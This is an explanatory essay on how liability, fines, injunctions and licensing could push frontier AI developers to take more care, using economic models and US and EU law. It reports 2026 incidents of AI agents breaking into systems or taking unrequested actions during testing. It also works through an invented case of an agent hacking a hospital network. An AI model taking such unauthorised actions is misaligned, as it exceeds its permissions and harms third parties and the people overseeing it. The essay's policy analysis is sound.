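# Liability and Penalties as Incentives in AI Safety Regulation

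## Why a developer may take too little care, and what law can do about it

Liability and penalties are legal tools that make a company pay when it causes harm or breaks a safety duty. In AI policy, the debate about them mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a small class of events in which a model helps to kill many people or causes billions of dollars in damage. Developers can make such events less likely by testing a model for longer before releasing it, guarding it better against theft, limiting what it may do without a human's approval, or withholding a feature. Lawyers and economists call these steps "care". Care takes money and time, and liability and penalties are meant to make developers take more care by making carelessness more expensive.

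### Who gains from a fast release and who loses

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who had no part in making it. The textbook example is a factory that empties its waste into a river. The owner saves the cost of treating the waste, but the fishery downstream loses fish, and that loss doesn't appear in the factory's accounts.

In a blog post for LawAI, a legal research organisation, University of Houston law professor Gabriel Weil argues that frontier AI developers and their customers capture most of the benefit of more capable systems, while most of the risk falls on third parties who never had a choice. He regards this as the main market failure in AI risk.

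A developer that has finished training a model could spend another three months testing it. The delay would lose it three months of revenue, and perhaps some customers permanently to a rival. The testing would lower the chance of a catastrophe, but the developer has a financial reason to count only the losses it would bear itself, such as the withdrawn product, lost customers, a lower share price, and possibly the end of the company. It has no such reason to count deaths and damage among strangers unless a court or regulator makes it account for them. Extra testing will therefore sometimes benefit society overall but leave the developer worse off.

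Harm to customers is a milder problem because the developer has a commercial reason to fix it. Someone whose AI model gives bad tax advice can complain, switch to another model or refuse to pay. But if an AI agent disables a city's water system, the residents may never have bought anything from the agent's developer, so they can't put pressure on it by taking their business elsewhere.

Even a developer that cares about safety can take too little care. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent holds that the labs "can slow down any time they want to", as Pringle reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026), and legally they can. Earlier the same month, Dario Amodei, who heads the developer Anthropic, had called on the labs to slow down, but he suggested that coordinating safety standards and making them binding would take US government support. Competition explains why a company might want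 both a slowdown and binding standards. If one developer pauses and a rival releases a similar model anyway, the cautious company bears the full burden of the delay and the public is little safer. Honest disagreement about risk adds to the problem, because when several developers estimate the danger of a similar model, the one with the lowest estimate tends to release first, and that estimate may be the most mistaken.

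The argument is weakest in its assumption about benefits. Suppose a model helps chemists find a drug, and patients who never pay the developer live longer. A fast release then has outside benefits as well as outside risks, and a law that charged the developer for every outside loss but gave it no credit for outside gains could make it release too slowly. How much this matters depends on how large the outside benefits are and whether a delay destroys them or only postpones them. The possibility is a reason to be careful in setting how much a developer should pay, but it does not justify a rule under which the developer pays nothing.

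Weil also points out that liability does little to encourage safety research that benefits other companies. Safety research is a public good, because once one developer publishes a better method for monitoring its models, every rival can use it for free. A company that cannot charge for such knowledge will produce too little of it. Damages make a developer pay for harm from its own models, but they do not reward it for making other companies' models safer.

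### Five legal instruments

The oldest way to make people account for the losses they cause strangers is to make them pay damages. A driver who runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg owes the cyclist the hospital bill and the lost wages. Such a case ordinarily falls under negligence, which makes drivers liable only if they took less than reasonable care. A driver who followed every rule and hit a cyclist who swerved without warning would owe nothing, and the cyclist would bear the loss.

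Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes no matter how much care it took. Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are rubble from a neighbour's dynamite blasting and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger. Courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can put others at great risk even when done carefully. Weil likens frontier AI development to these activities. The choice between strict liability and negligence matters most when a careful developer still causes a disaster, because only strict liability shifts the loss from the victims to the developer.

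A civil penalty is a fine that a public authority seeks for breaching a duty, whether or not anyone was harmed. A health inspector who finds raw chicken in a warm kitchen can fine the restaurant even if no customer has fallen ill. The money goes to the state, and the amount need not be related to anyone's loss.

Criminal penalties add the threat of prison and the stigma of a conviction, but prosecutors must meet a higher standard of proof. These penalties can apply even when no one is harmed. Drunk driving, for example, is a crime even on an empty road, and a more serious one if the driver kills someone. Most serious offences also require a guilty state of mind, which fits badly with AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by themselves, such as operating a computer. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, as Stanciuc noted in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent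 blame unclear* (2026), and intent is hard to attribute to an agent acting alone.

A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. A homeowner whose neighbour is digging a deep pit against their shared wall can ask a judge to halt the work before the wall collapses. Anyone who disobeys an injunction can be fined or jailed for contempt of court. A developer ordered to withdraw a model would immediately lose the revenue from it.

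Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer rather than the authority. In many cities, nobody may move into a new apartment block until an inspector has approved it. If the builder cannot satisfy the inspector, the apartments stay empty, even if the authority has not shown that the building is dangerous. Under a licensing system for AI, a developer would likewise earn nothing from a finished model until it was approved.

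### Before or after harm, and what sets the instrument off

In *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, the economist Steven Shavell (1993) compared legal tools by the type of sanction, the stage at which someone acts, and who acts. For AI catastrophes, two distinctions matter most: whether the tool applies before harm (ex ante) or after it (ex post), and whether harm or conduct triggers it.

| Instrument | Everyday example | When it acts | What triggers it |
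|---|---|---|---|
| Damages, strict liability | Dynamite blasting | After harm | Harm |
| Damages, negligence | Running a red light into a cyclist | After harm | Harm together with careless conduct |
| Civil penalty | Warm chicken in a restaurant kitchen | Before harm, or after it | Conduct |
| Criminal penalty | Drunk driving | Before harm, or after it | Conduct, with a graver charge if harm follows |
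| Injunction | A pit beside a shared wall | Usually before harm | Conduct that threatens harm |
| Licensing | A new apartment block | Before the activity starts | The activity itself |

It is easy to confuse the event that prompts an investigation with the offence being punished. After a plane crash, a regulator may fine the airline for inspections it skipped. The crash prompted the investigation, but the offence is skipping the inspections, and the airline would have owed the fine even if every flight had landed safely.

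Every instrument in the table, including damages, is also meant to change behaviour before harm occurs. A developer that expects to pay damages later has a reason to test now. But damages have this effect only if the developer believes that victims could trace the harm to its model, that a court would find it liable, and that the company would still exist to pay. Inspection before harm occurs does not depend on these beliefs.

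The argument for a harm trigger is that a developer knows its own model far better than any official does, and damages leave it free to pick whichever precautions work best. A conduct trigger requires someone to write the duty down in advance. Because models change every few months, the written duty may list last year's precautions, and a company can comply fully and still be dangerous.

In *The Developing Law of AI*, Kaminski points out that AI harms tend to be systemic and to occur at scale, and that litigants have trouble proving what caused them. Some are still only risks of future harm, and a damages claim ordinarily requires a loss that has already happened. These problems make liability difficult to impose and favour regulation, though Kaminski sees drawbacks in regulation too. One is that choosing to regulate a risk already means choosing to develop and use the systems that carry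 it, when a more precautionary approach was available.

Legal scholars disagree about whether tort law or administrative regulation should lead. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, should mostly fill gaps until proper administrative regulation exists. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability deals directly with the core policy problem. Fines and licences can also make a developer take account of strangers' losses, so the externality alone does not settle the dispute. The special advantage of damages is that they grow with the harm, and no official has to estimate the harm beforehand. It is unclear whether this advantage remains when the harm is a catastrophe.

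### What counts as a catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The definition of "catastrophic risk", which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, combines a scale of harm with a kind of behaviour. On scale, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. That harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

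- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

To count as catastrophic, a risk has to meet both the harm threshold and the condition on model behaviour. Summaries are sometimes unclear about this. The Future of Privacy Forum's otherwise useful *California's SB 53* lists the two as alternatives. On that reading, any model that escaped its developer's control would pose a catastrophic risk, even if the likely harm were trivial.

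The law counts only harm from a "single incident". If a model helped to bring about a thousand unconnected frauds that together cost $2 billion, the total would pass the money threshold, but no single fraud would. The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. "Materially contribute" is a fairly low bar, because the model need not be the main cause. The definition also covers developing, storing and using a model, so a risk can count before any customer has access.

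The number 50 has no deep basis. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 deaths, with the same $1 billion alternative. The definition mainly determines which dangers a large developer's published safety framework must address and some of the incidents the developer must report. The Legislature stated in its findings that safety would partly depend on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". That is close to what an economist would recommend, but it is not one of the duties that carry a fine.

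### Why the question became urgent in 2026

According to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that models in an internal test had attacked the data pipelines of another AI company, Hugging Face. Two members of Congress introduced a "kill switch" bill within days. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website after a practice form failed to load, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The White House at first looked to liability. Bessent told Congress that making creators liable for what they build was the best way to guarantee safety. Weil warned, as Stanciuc reported, that existing law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something a person could be prosecuted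 for. In November officials from the White House's AI task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months, to make companies more willing to report incidents. Eastland called this a turnaround in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (2026).

Congress meanwhile produced rival bills that use most of the instruments above. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, while a draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader bills that were under discussion by early December. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, and the FRONTIER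 Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It is the only one with a Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

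## How expected payments change a developer's choices

The sponsors of these bills assume that a developer will take more care if carelessness costs it more. To work out how much more care, economists have a standard model that they developed for cases like car crashes and factory pollution. It assumes that the company adds up the costs of each option and picks the one with the smallest total. The model is crude, but it gives definite answers, and some of them remain correct even when the company miscalculates.

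### The best level of care

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, starts with accidents that only the injurer can prevent, which is roughly how a frontier developer stands towards a city full of strangers. Let x be what the developer spends on care in a year, p(x) the chance of a catastrophe that year, and H the size of the harm in dollars. More spending lowers p, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The yearly cost to society is

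x + p(x)H

which is the money spent on care plus the expected harm (the harm multiplied by its chance). The best level of care, x*, makes this sum as small as possible. One more dollar of care adds 1 to the first term and takes −p′(x)H off the second, where p′(x) is the rate at which the chance changes as spending rises. It is a negative number, hence the minus sign. The extra dollar is worth spending as long as it removes more than a dollar of expected harm, so the best level is where

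−p′(x*)H = 1.

In practice, a developer usually has to adopt a safeguard whole or not at all. Suppose, using invented figures, that a team monitoring a model's use around the clock costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. The team lowers the expected harm from $100 million a year to $50 million, so after subtracting its cost, society is $30 million a year better off if the developer hires it.

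Suppose a second safeguard also costs $20 million but only cuts the chance from 0.5% to 0.4%. It removes $10 million of expected harm, so it isn't worth buying, and the best level of care leaves a 0.5% yearly chance of catastrophe. This result depends heavily on H, which has to include deaths and suffering as well as property damage. If H were $50 billion, the second safeguard would remove $50 million of expected harm and would easily be worth its price. Someone who finds a 0.5% chance unacceptable may really think that H is too low.

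### Why strict liability and negligence can lead to the same care

Under strict liability, the developer pays H whenever its model causes the harm. Its expected yearly cost is then x + p(x)H, the same sum that society wants to minimise. That cost is $100 million without the safeguard and $70 million with it, so the developer buys the safeguard.

Under negligence, a court decides what counts as due care. If it sets the standard at x*, a developer with the safeguard pays $20 million a year for it and owes no damages, while a developer without it expects to pay $100 million in damages. A developer therefore buys the safeguard but has no reason to take more care, since that would cost money without reducing what it owes. The economist John Brown first proved in 1973 that both rules produce the best level of care.

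The best-known legal version of this comparison comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. In January 1944, a tug crew accidentally set adrift a barge carrying flour owned by the US government, and the barge sank. Its attendant had gone ashore. Judge Learned Hand made the barge owner's duty depend on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under what lawyers call the Hand formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L.

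In the running example, B is $20 million and L is $10 billion. P must be the reduction in the chance of harm from the safeguard, which is 0.5 percentage points. PL is therefore $50 million, which exceeds B, so a developer without the safeguard is negligent. If a court used the whole 1% chance of harm as P, it would calculate PL as $100 million. It would then find a developer negligent for rejecting a $60 million safeguard with the same effect, even though that safeguard would cost more than the $50 million of expected harm it prevented.

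The two rules lead to different results once the developer can choose how widely to deploy its agent. Suppose it could launch the agent in a new market and earn $40 million a year before paying for safety. The launch would create the same risk again and need its own $20 million safeguard. Under negligence, the developer buys the safeguard, owes nothing more and keeps $20 million, so it launches. Strangers bear the remaining $50 million a year of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for that harm as well as the safeguard, a total of $70 million, so it stays out. This is the right result unless the launch greatly benefits outsiders.

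The difference in scale, first worked out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980), seems especially important for frontier AI. A court can ask whether a company monitored its model properly, but it would struggle to judge whether the company released the model too widely or should have trained a smaller one. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008), a dictionary entry, lists research and development among the choices that are difficult to include in a negligence standard. Those choices may affect the risk more than any precaution added afterwards.

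Courts also have more to determine under negligence. A court applying strict liability only has to establish who caused the harm and measure it, while a court applying negligence must also work out x* and how much care the developer actually took. If developers can't predict how a court will judge them, they may take too much care, because a margin of safety protects them from a mistaken finding. If the standard is predictable but too low, they will take only the care it requires. If it is far too high, ignoring it can cost them less than meeting it. In the running example, a developer that bought the $20 million safeguard and accepted being found negligent would expect to pay $70 million in total, so it would do better to ignore a standard that required $90 million of precautions.

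Only strict liability makes a careful developer pay for its victims' losses, but in Shavell's model this difference matters less because both developers and victims can buy insurance. An insurer that could observe the developer's care would charge it $100 million a year without the safeguard and $50 million with it, so the developer would still buy the safeguard. If the insurer can't observe care, full cover would remove the incentive to be careful, so such policies typically cover only part of the loss. It is far from clear that insurers would sell enough cover for an AI catastrophe.

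### What happens when the developer might not have to pay

So far the developer has always paid when it should. Now suppose courts would hold it liable only 30% of the time, perhaps because victims often couldn't prove which model was involved. Under strict liability, its expected damages are $30 million a year without the safeguard and $15 million with it. The safeguard saves the developer $15 million but costs $20 million, so the developer doesn't buy it, although society would still gain $30 million a year if it did.

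A developer's incentive to buy the safeguard depends on how much the safeguard would reduce its expected payment, not on the payment's size. A developer that expected to pay $1 billion a year with or without the safeguard would have no more reason to buy it than one that expected to pay nothing.

| Rule | Yearly cost without the safeguard | Yearly cost with the safeguard | Does the developer buy? |
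|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $20 million | No |
| Strict liability, always enforced | $100 million | $70 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, enforced 30% of the time | $30 million | $35 million | No |
| Negligence, always enforced | $100 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Negligence, enforced 30% of the time | $30 million | $20 million | Yes |

Negligence gives the developer a stronger incentive to buy the safeguard than strict liability does, because buying it removes the whole expected payment instead of half. Under strict liability, the developer buys only if the chance of being made to pay is above 40%, while under negligence a 20% chance is enough. This advantage would disappear if the developer could show that the catastrophe would sometimes have happened even with the safeguard, and a court charged it only for the extra harm. Its saving would then fall back to $15 million,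 and it would not buy the safeguard. Shavell thinks courts often lack the information to separate out the extra harm.

The table leaves out losses the developer would suffer even without a lawsuit, such as business from customers who leave after a disaster. If a catastrophe would cost the developer more than $1 billion in lost business, the safeguard's value rises by more than $5 million a year. Even the developer facing strict liability at 30% would then buy it.

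Courts can also make up for the times a developer escapes liability by raising damages when it is held liable. If the harm is H and the chance of being held liable is q, damages of H/q bring the expected payment back to H. For a $10 billion harm and a 30% chance of liability, damages would be $10 billion / 0.3, or about $33.3 billion. The economic argument for punitive damages rests largely on this multiplier. Shavell would apply it to a company that dumps toxic waste at night, but not to one that causes harm in plain view.

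The multiplier doesn't have to be exact. In the example, any award above about $13.3 billion would make the developer buy the safeguard. But if a court awarded $33.3 billion in a case where the developer had no chance of escaping liability, the wasteful second safeguard would also look worthwhile, since it would save $33 million in expected damages for $20 million. A harder problem is that a court would need to estimate q for a kind of disaster that may never have happened before. The developer would also need enough money to pay the award.

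The same reasoning applies to fines. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker applied the standard economic theory of choice to crime. In his account, an offender compares the gain from an offence with the expected penalty, which is the size of the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. A $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction has an expected penalty of $100. A government can therefore raise the fine and use fewer inspectors without weakening deterrence, at least for offenders who respond only to the expected penalty. People who like taking risks respond more to the chance of being caught than to the size of the punishment. Becker also accepted that some offences are too expensive to prevent, just as the care model allows for some remaining risk.

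Suppose a regulator requires the $20 million safeguard and would detect its absence in one year out of four. A fine above $80 million would then make buying the safeguard cheaper, on average, than going without it. Such a fine has a larger effect than a $10 billion damages award enforced 30% of the time, because the developer pays the fine whenever an inspector finds the safeguard missing but owes damages only after a catastrophe. Real AI laws may not set fines near this level.

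### Choosing between liability and regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that help a government decide whether liability or regulation will work better for a particular risk: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run.

The best argument for relying on liability is that officials may not know how dangerous an act is. Without that knowledge they will struggle to set the right fine, whereas liability follows harm, which is itself evidence of danger. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives the example of a live wire left exposed, where the state may have no idea how likely someone is to step on it. A frontier developer knows its own model best, but a government may know more about the outside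 world, including secret information about which biological agents or power grid weaknesses an attacker could exploit. For some risks neither knows much, which weakens the case for leaving the decision to the developer.

A company cannot pay out more than it has, and the harms at issue could exceed the assets of even a very large developer. This is a reason to favor regulation over liability.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit is harder to judge. Victims of a $10 billion disaster will notice it, unlike people slowly poisoned by an odourless chemical, but they may be unable to trace it to a particular developer. Suppose an attacker used models from three companies to plan an assault on a power grid, and investigators think each model is equally likely to have supplied the crucial help. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the loss. Because each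 developer's chance of having done so is only one in three, all three would escape liability, and if they could foresee this they would have little reason to take care. Under proportional liability, which courts have sometimes used, each would pay a third of the damages.

Courts also sometimes excuse defendants when harm came about in a freakish way. Shavell's example is a dog that drinks nitroglycerin at a mining site and explodes. He points out that almost any accident looks extraordinarily unlikely when described in enough detail. A developer's lawyers could probably argue that the first AI catastrophe of any kind was too unlikely for the developer to be held liable.

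Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts only have to act after harm occurs. Shavell (2012) makes this argument specifically for negligence in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. In the running example, a regulator would inspect the developer every year, while a court might examine the developer's care once in a century.

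This advantage looks weak for frontier AI. There are so few frontier developers that inspecting all of them would be cheap compared with inspecting every driver or restaurant. Litigation is also expensive. By several estimates that Shavell cites, the tort system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that victims receive. At that ratio, a 0.5% yearly chance of a $10 billion award would mean at least $50 million a year in expected legal costs, more than twice the price of the safeguard. The estimates come from ordinary cases, and the ratio would probably be lower in one enormous case, but liability can still be expensive to administer when harm is rare.

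Together, the four factors favour regulation for catastrophic risks and liability for many smaller ones. Shavell reached a similar conclusion about other industries, where he thought liability suited the typical accident but activities with serious hazards to health or the environment needed direct constraints. A government can also use both, with regulation setting a minimum and damages giving a developer some reason to exceed it.

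### Penalising the act instead of the harm

When harm is rare, a penalty for the act itself can deter people who have far too few assets to be deterred by a penalty for the harm. Shavell drew this distinction in his 1993 paper and gave an example in his 2003 chapter. Suppose an act brings a person a benefit of 50 but has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000, so its expected harm is 100. If the law penalises the person only when harm occurs, they must have at least 500 to lose to be deterred, since 10% of 500 is 50. If the penalty for the act is certain, assets of 50 are enough.

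With catastrophes the gap is much wider. In the running example, damages justify the $20 million safeguard only if the developer stands to lose at least $4 billion in a catastrophe (0.5% of $4 billion is $20 million). If the regulator is sure to notice that the safeguard is missing, a fine of slightly more than $20 million is enough to justify it.

Penalising acts is difficult because officials must know which ones to penalise. According to Shavell, governments therefore regulate what they can judge with fair confidence and check easily. For example, they require a hotel to have sprinklers but don't usually limit how much wood it stores in the basement. For a frontier developer, they might similarly require secure storage for the model or a completed set of tests. Whether the testers asked the right questions is harder to judge and check, though it may matter more.

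Act-based rules also create more work, because most dangerous acts never cause harm. For ordinary accidents, Shavell guesses that a legal system that judged every dangerous act would face at least a thousand times as many cases as tort law does now. The workload is much less of an obstacle when there are only a few frontier developers.

### Does a real developer calculate like this?

The model assumes that a company knows p and acts in its own long-run financial interest. Neither assumption is safe.

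The person who decides whether to use a safeguard may leave the company long before anything goes wrong. Suppose a chief executive expects to stay for five years and receives 1% of profits as a bonus. Skipping the safeguard raises the bonus by $200,000 a year, or $1 million in total. Over the five years, the safeguard would have cut the chance of a catastrophe from about 4.9% to 2.5%. Skipping it pays for the executive unless a catastrophe would cost them personally more than about $41 million. Losing the job might not cost that much. A founder with most of their wealth in the company's shares has far more to lose, and many executives would want to avoid a disaster for reasons other than money. But a fine on the company doesn't automatically become a cost to the person making the decision. Rules that take back past bonuses or hold managers personally responsible would put more of the cost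 on that person.

Optimism is a bigger problem for liability. If the developer believes the risk is a tenth of its true size, it thinks the safeguard cuts the risk from 0.1% to 0.05%. It then expects the safeguard to save it only $5 million under fully enforced strict liability and $10 million under negligence, so it does not buy the safeguard in either case. Higher damages could make up for this in principle, but a court would have to know how optimistic the developer had been. A fine for not having the safeguard avoids this problem because the developer only has to believe that an inspector will come.

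An optimistic developer might not be making an obvious mistake, since there is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate p. To decide whether a $20 million safeguard against a $10 billion harm is worthwhile, people only need to agree on whether it lowers the risk by more than 0.2 percentage points. But even that may be difficult when estimates of the total risk differ by a factor of a hundred. Under strict liability, the developer decides how much care to take based on its own estimate. Under negligence, a court also has to estimate the risk, and it does so after a disaster, when the disaster is likely to seem more predictable than it was. If a regulator writes the rule, the rule depends on the officials' estimate, which may be as wrong as the developer's.

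These objections show that damages equal to the harm produce exactly the best level of care only if the estimate of p is accurate and managers treat the company's losses as their own. A developer is still more likely to buy a safeguard if leaving it out costs more, and a low chance of paying can still cancel out even a very large award. The objections strengthen the argument for penalising acts, because it doesn't depend on the developer believing in the catastrophe. But officials would have to name a safeguard that works, which they may often be unable to do.

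## Who can sue an AI developer, and on what grounds

Damages influence a developer only if it expects someone to win them. Because Congress has been slow to pass AI laws, suing under existing law is for now one of the main ways to get compensation, as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out. Judges developed most of that law for human wrongdoers and physical products. An invented case helps show where a lawsuit might fail.

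A delivery company uses an AI agent, built on a frontier developer's model, to book unloading times at the places it supplies. One night a hospital's booking page stops working. Without any unusual instruction, the agent breaks into the hospital's network to look for another way to book and disables a server in the process. The hospital's systems are down for three days. A patient whose operation is delayed suffers a permanent injury. The hospital loses records and $6 million in revenue, and the firm that runs its cafeteria loses $200,000 in sales. The patient, the hospital and the cafeteria firm have never dealt with the developer.

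*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), lists several similar incidents from 2026, including OpenAI agents that broke into a nonpublic Australian government Medicare portal and a Google model that hacked three companies during testing. Responsibility is easier to trace when a developer is testing its own model than in the hospital case, where a customer stands between the developer and the victims.

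### Negligence in the United States

The patient would probably start with negligence. To win, they must show that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the law compensates losses of that kind.

Duty looks like the easiest part of a negligence claim to establish. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) says negligence law imposes a general duty to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable physical injuries, and a company that sells agents able to operate computers can foresee that one might hurt a stranger. But Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says in Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) that it remains unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to any harm, or whether users share the responsibility.

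Breach is harder to prove. The patient must identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken, such as blocking the agent from using passwords it had not been given, and show that this developer did not take it. The industry has few settled practices to compare the developer's conduct with, and most of the evidence is inside the company. American courts can order a defendant to hand over documents, but usually only after the claimant has described a plausible case. The US telecommunications agency NTIA notes in *Liability Rules and Standards* that people harmed by an AI system may struggle even to recognise that it was involved.

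If the developer did everything a reasonable company would do and the agent broke in anyway, the patient would lose a negligence suit. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. In the economic model, negligence liability can still give developers a reason to take reasonable care, but not to deploy fewer agents.

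To prove causation, the patient must show that the injury would probably not have happened if the developer had been careful, and that the injury was closely enough connected to the carelessness. Courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not whether the defendant could have predicted every step, so an agent's unpredictable behaviour would not necessarily protect the developer. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) disputes the common assumption that an AI system's unpredictability prevents a claimant from proving causation. After the incidents of 2026, a developer would struggle to argue that unauthorised access by an agent was an unforeseeable type of harm.

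Now suppose an extortionist used the agent to attack the hospital. Courts often treat a later crime as breaking the link between the original carelessness and the harm. They make an exception if the conduct was careless because it risked such a crime, as when a landlord ignores a broken front-door lock and a burglar walks in. The patient would argue that safeguards against hacking exist to stop people like the extortionist. That seems right, but the developer could reply that a determined criminal would have used another company's model, and the patient might be unable to prove otherwise.

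Victims must succeed on duty, breach and causation to win, so uncertainty about each lowers their overall chance. Suppose that victims in the running example had an independent 60% chance of succeeding on each. They would win about 22% of the time. A developer without the $20 million safeguard would expect to pay $21.6 million a year, so the safeguard would only just be worth buying. If the chance on each were 55%, the expected payment would be about $16.6 million and the developer would not buy the safeguard.

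### Losses that nobody can recover

The patient's injury is clearly the kind of loss that negligence law compensates, but the cafeteria firm's lost sales probably are not. Under the economic loss rule, US courts generally refuse to award negligence damages for financial losses that do not result from injury to the claimant or damage to their property. The rule prevents one accident from leading to a long chain of claims by suppliers, customers and their own suppliers.

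The hospital falls somewhere in between. If the agent had physically wrecked a scanner, the hospital could claim for the scanner and probably for the income it lost while the scanner was out of use. It is less clear whether deleted records count as damaged property, and most of the $6 million might depend on the answer.

The rule matters greatly for catastrophes. An attack on a power grid would kill people, but much of the cost could be lost business at companies that suffered no physical damage. If such losses made up more than $6 billion of the $10 billion harm in the running example, the developer would owe less than $4 billion, and even fully enforced strict liability would not make the safeguard worthwhile for the developer.

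### Is a model a defective product?

Product liability is a promising alternative because it applies to commercial sellers, and most states let bystanders as well as buyers sue under it. The patient would first have to persuade a court that a model is a product, not a service. Courts have begun to accept this. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot developer to proceed, without deciding who should win.

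Product liability is only partly strict, though people often call it strict. If a factory leaves a bolt out of one car, the maker is liable however careful its inspectors were. But every copy of an AI model is the same, so a claimant will usually have to argue that the design is defective. Since an influential restatement of the law in 1998, many courts have judged designs by weighing their risks against their usefulness, and they often expect the claimant to point to a reasonable alternative design. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the AI policy writer Dean Ball corrected himself on this point and called the modern test more like negligence than strict liability.

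The patient therefore has to ask again what the developer should have done differently. They no longer have to prove that its staff were careless, but they may need an expert to show that a safer version of the model was feasible and would still have been useful. That could be expensive to prove when the model's own developers can't fully explain its behaviour.

### Treating the agent like an employee or a hacker

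If a human employee of the delivery company had broken into the hospital's network while trying to book a slot, the hospital might have sued the employer. Employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. *Insuring emerging risks* suggests that courts could plausibly extend this doctrine to AI agents. However, LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that under this doctrine an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, and the law does not currently treat an AI system as capable of committing one.

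Victims who sue under the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, face a similar problem because the law requires intent. Courts can apply it to agents when a company's own intentions are clear. PYMNTS reported that in March 2026 a federal court temporarily barred the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent from logging into customers' Amazon accounts, because the customers had authorised the access but Amazon had not. The agent was doing the job Perplexity offered it for. The hospital, by contrast, would have to show that somebody intended the break-in, although neither the developer nor the delivery company wanted it.

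Some scholars think this obstacle is less serious than it seems. The law firm Jones Walker describes an argument by Gervais and Nay that courts have never needed to look inside a defendant's mind, because they infer intent from conduct. Courts already attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. A court could do the same for an agent that repeatedly tried passwords until one worked. It would still have to decide whether that intent belonged to the developer, the delivery company or both. In criminal cases, judges also tend to be reluctant to read a statute broadly.

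The hospital might also ask the court to treat the deployment of powerful agents as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would bring full strict liability. But courts rarely add activities to that category, and using ordinary business software looks very different from those already in it, such as blasting with dynamite. The argument would be stronger if the developer had found that its model could attack a power grid.

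### What contracts can change

The developer's contract with the delivery company probably limits what the developer owes if the agent malfunctions. It can't take away the hospital's right to sue, because the hospital never signed it. But it may contain an indemnity, a promise by the delivery company to reimburse the developer for what the developer has to pay others. The delivery company would then bear the cost, even though it can't retrain the model and perhaps can't afford the bill.

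The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, objects that developers use such contracts to push responsibility onto small businesses with little ability to test or fix the model. According to the institute's summary, its model product liability bill for US states would void these clauses and let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable. A victim could then collect the whole award from any one of the liable parties, who would divide the cost among themselves. If the delivery company were broke, the hospital could still collect in full from another liable party.

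Ball argues on Hyperdimensional that contracts can help with some harms to third parties. For example, a developer could require its customers to limit what an agent may access, and stop serving those that refuse. He accepts that contracts do not address the catastrophic harms that people in AI safety worry about. An indemnity from almost any customer would cover only a small fraction of the damage from such harms.

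### The same case in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, so the patient would not have to argue that a model is a product. A model released before that date remains under the 1985 directive unless a later substantial modification makes it a new product. The 1985 directive leaves it unclear whether software counts as a product.

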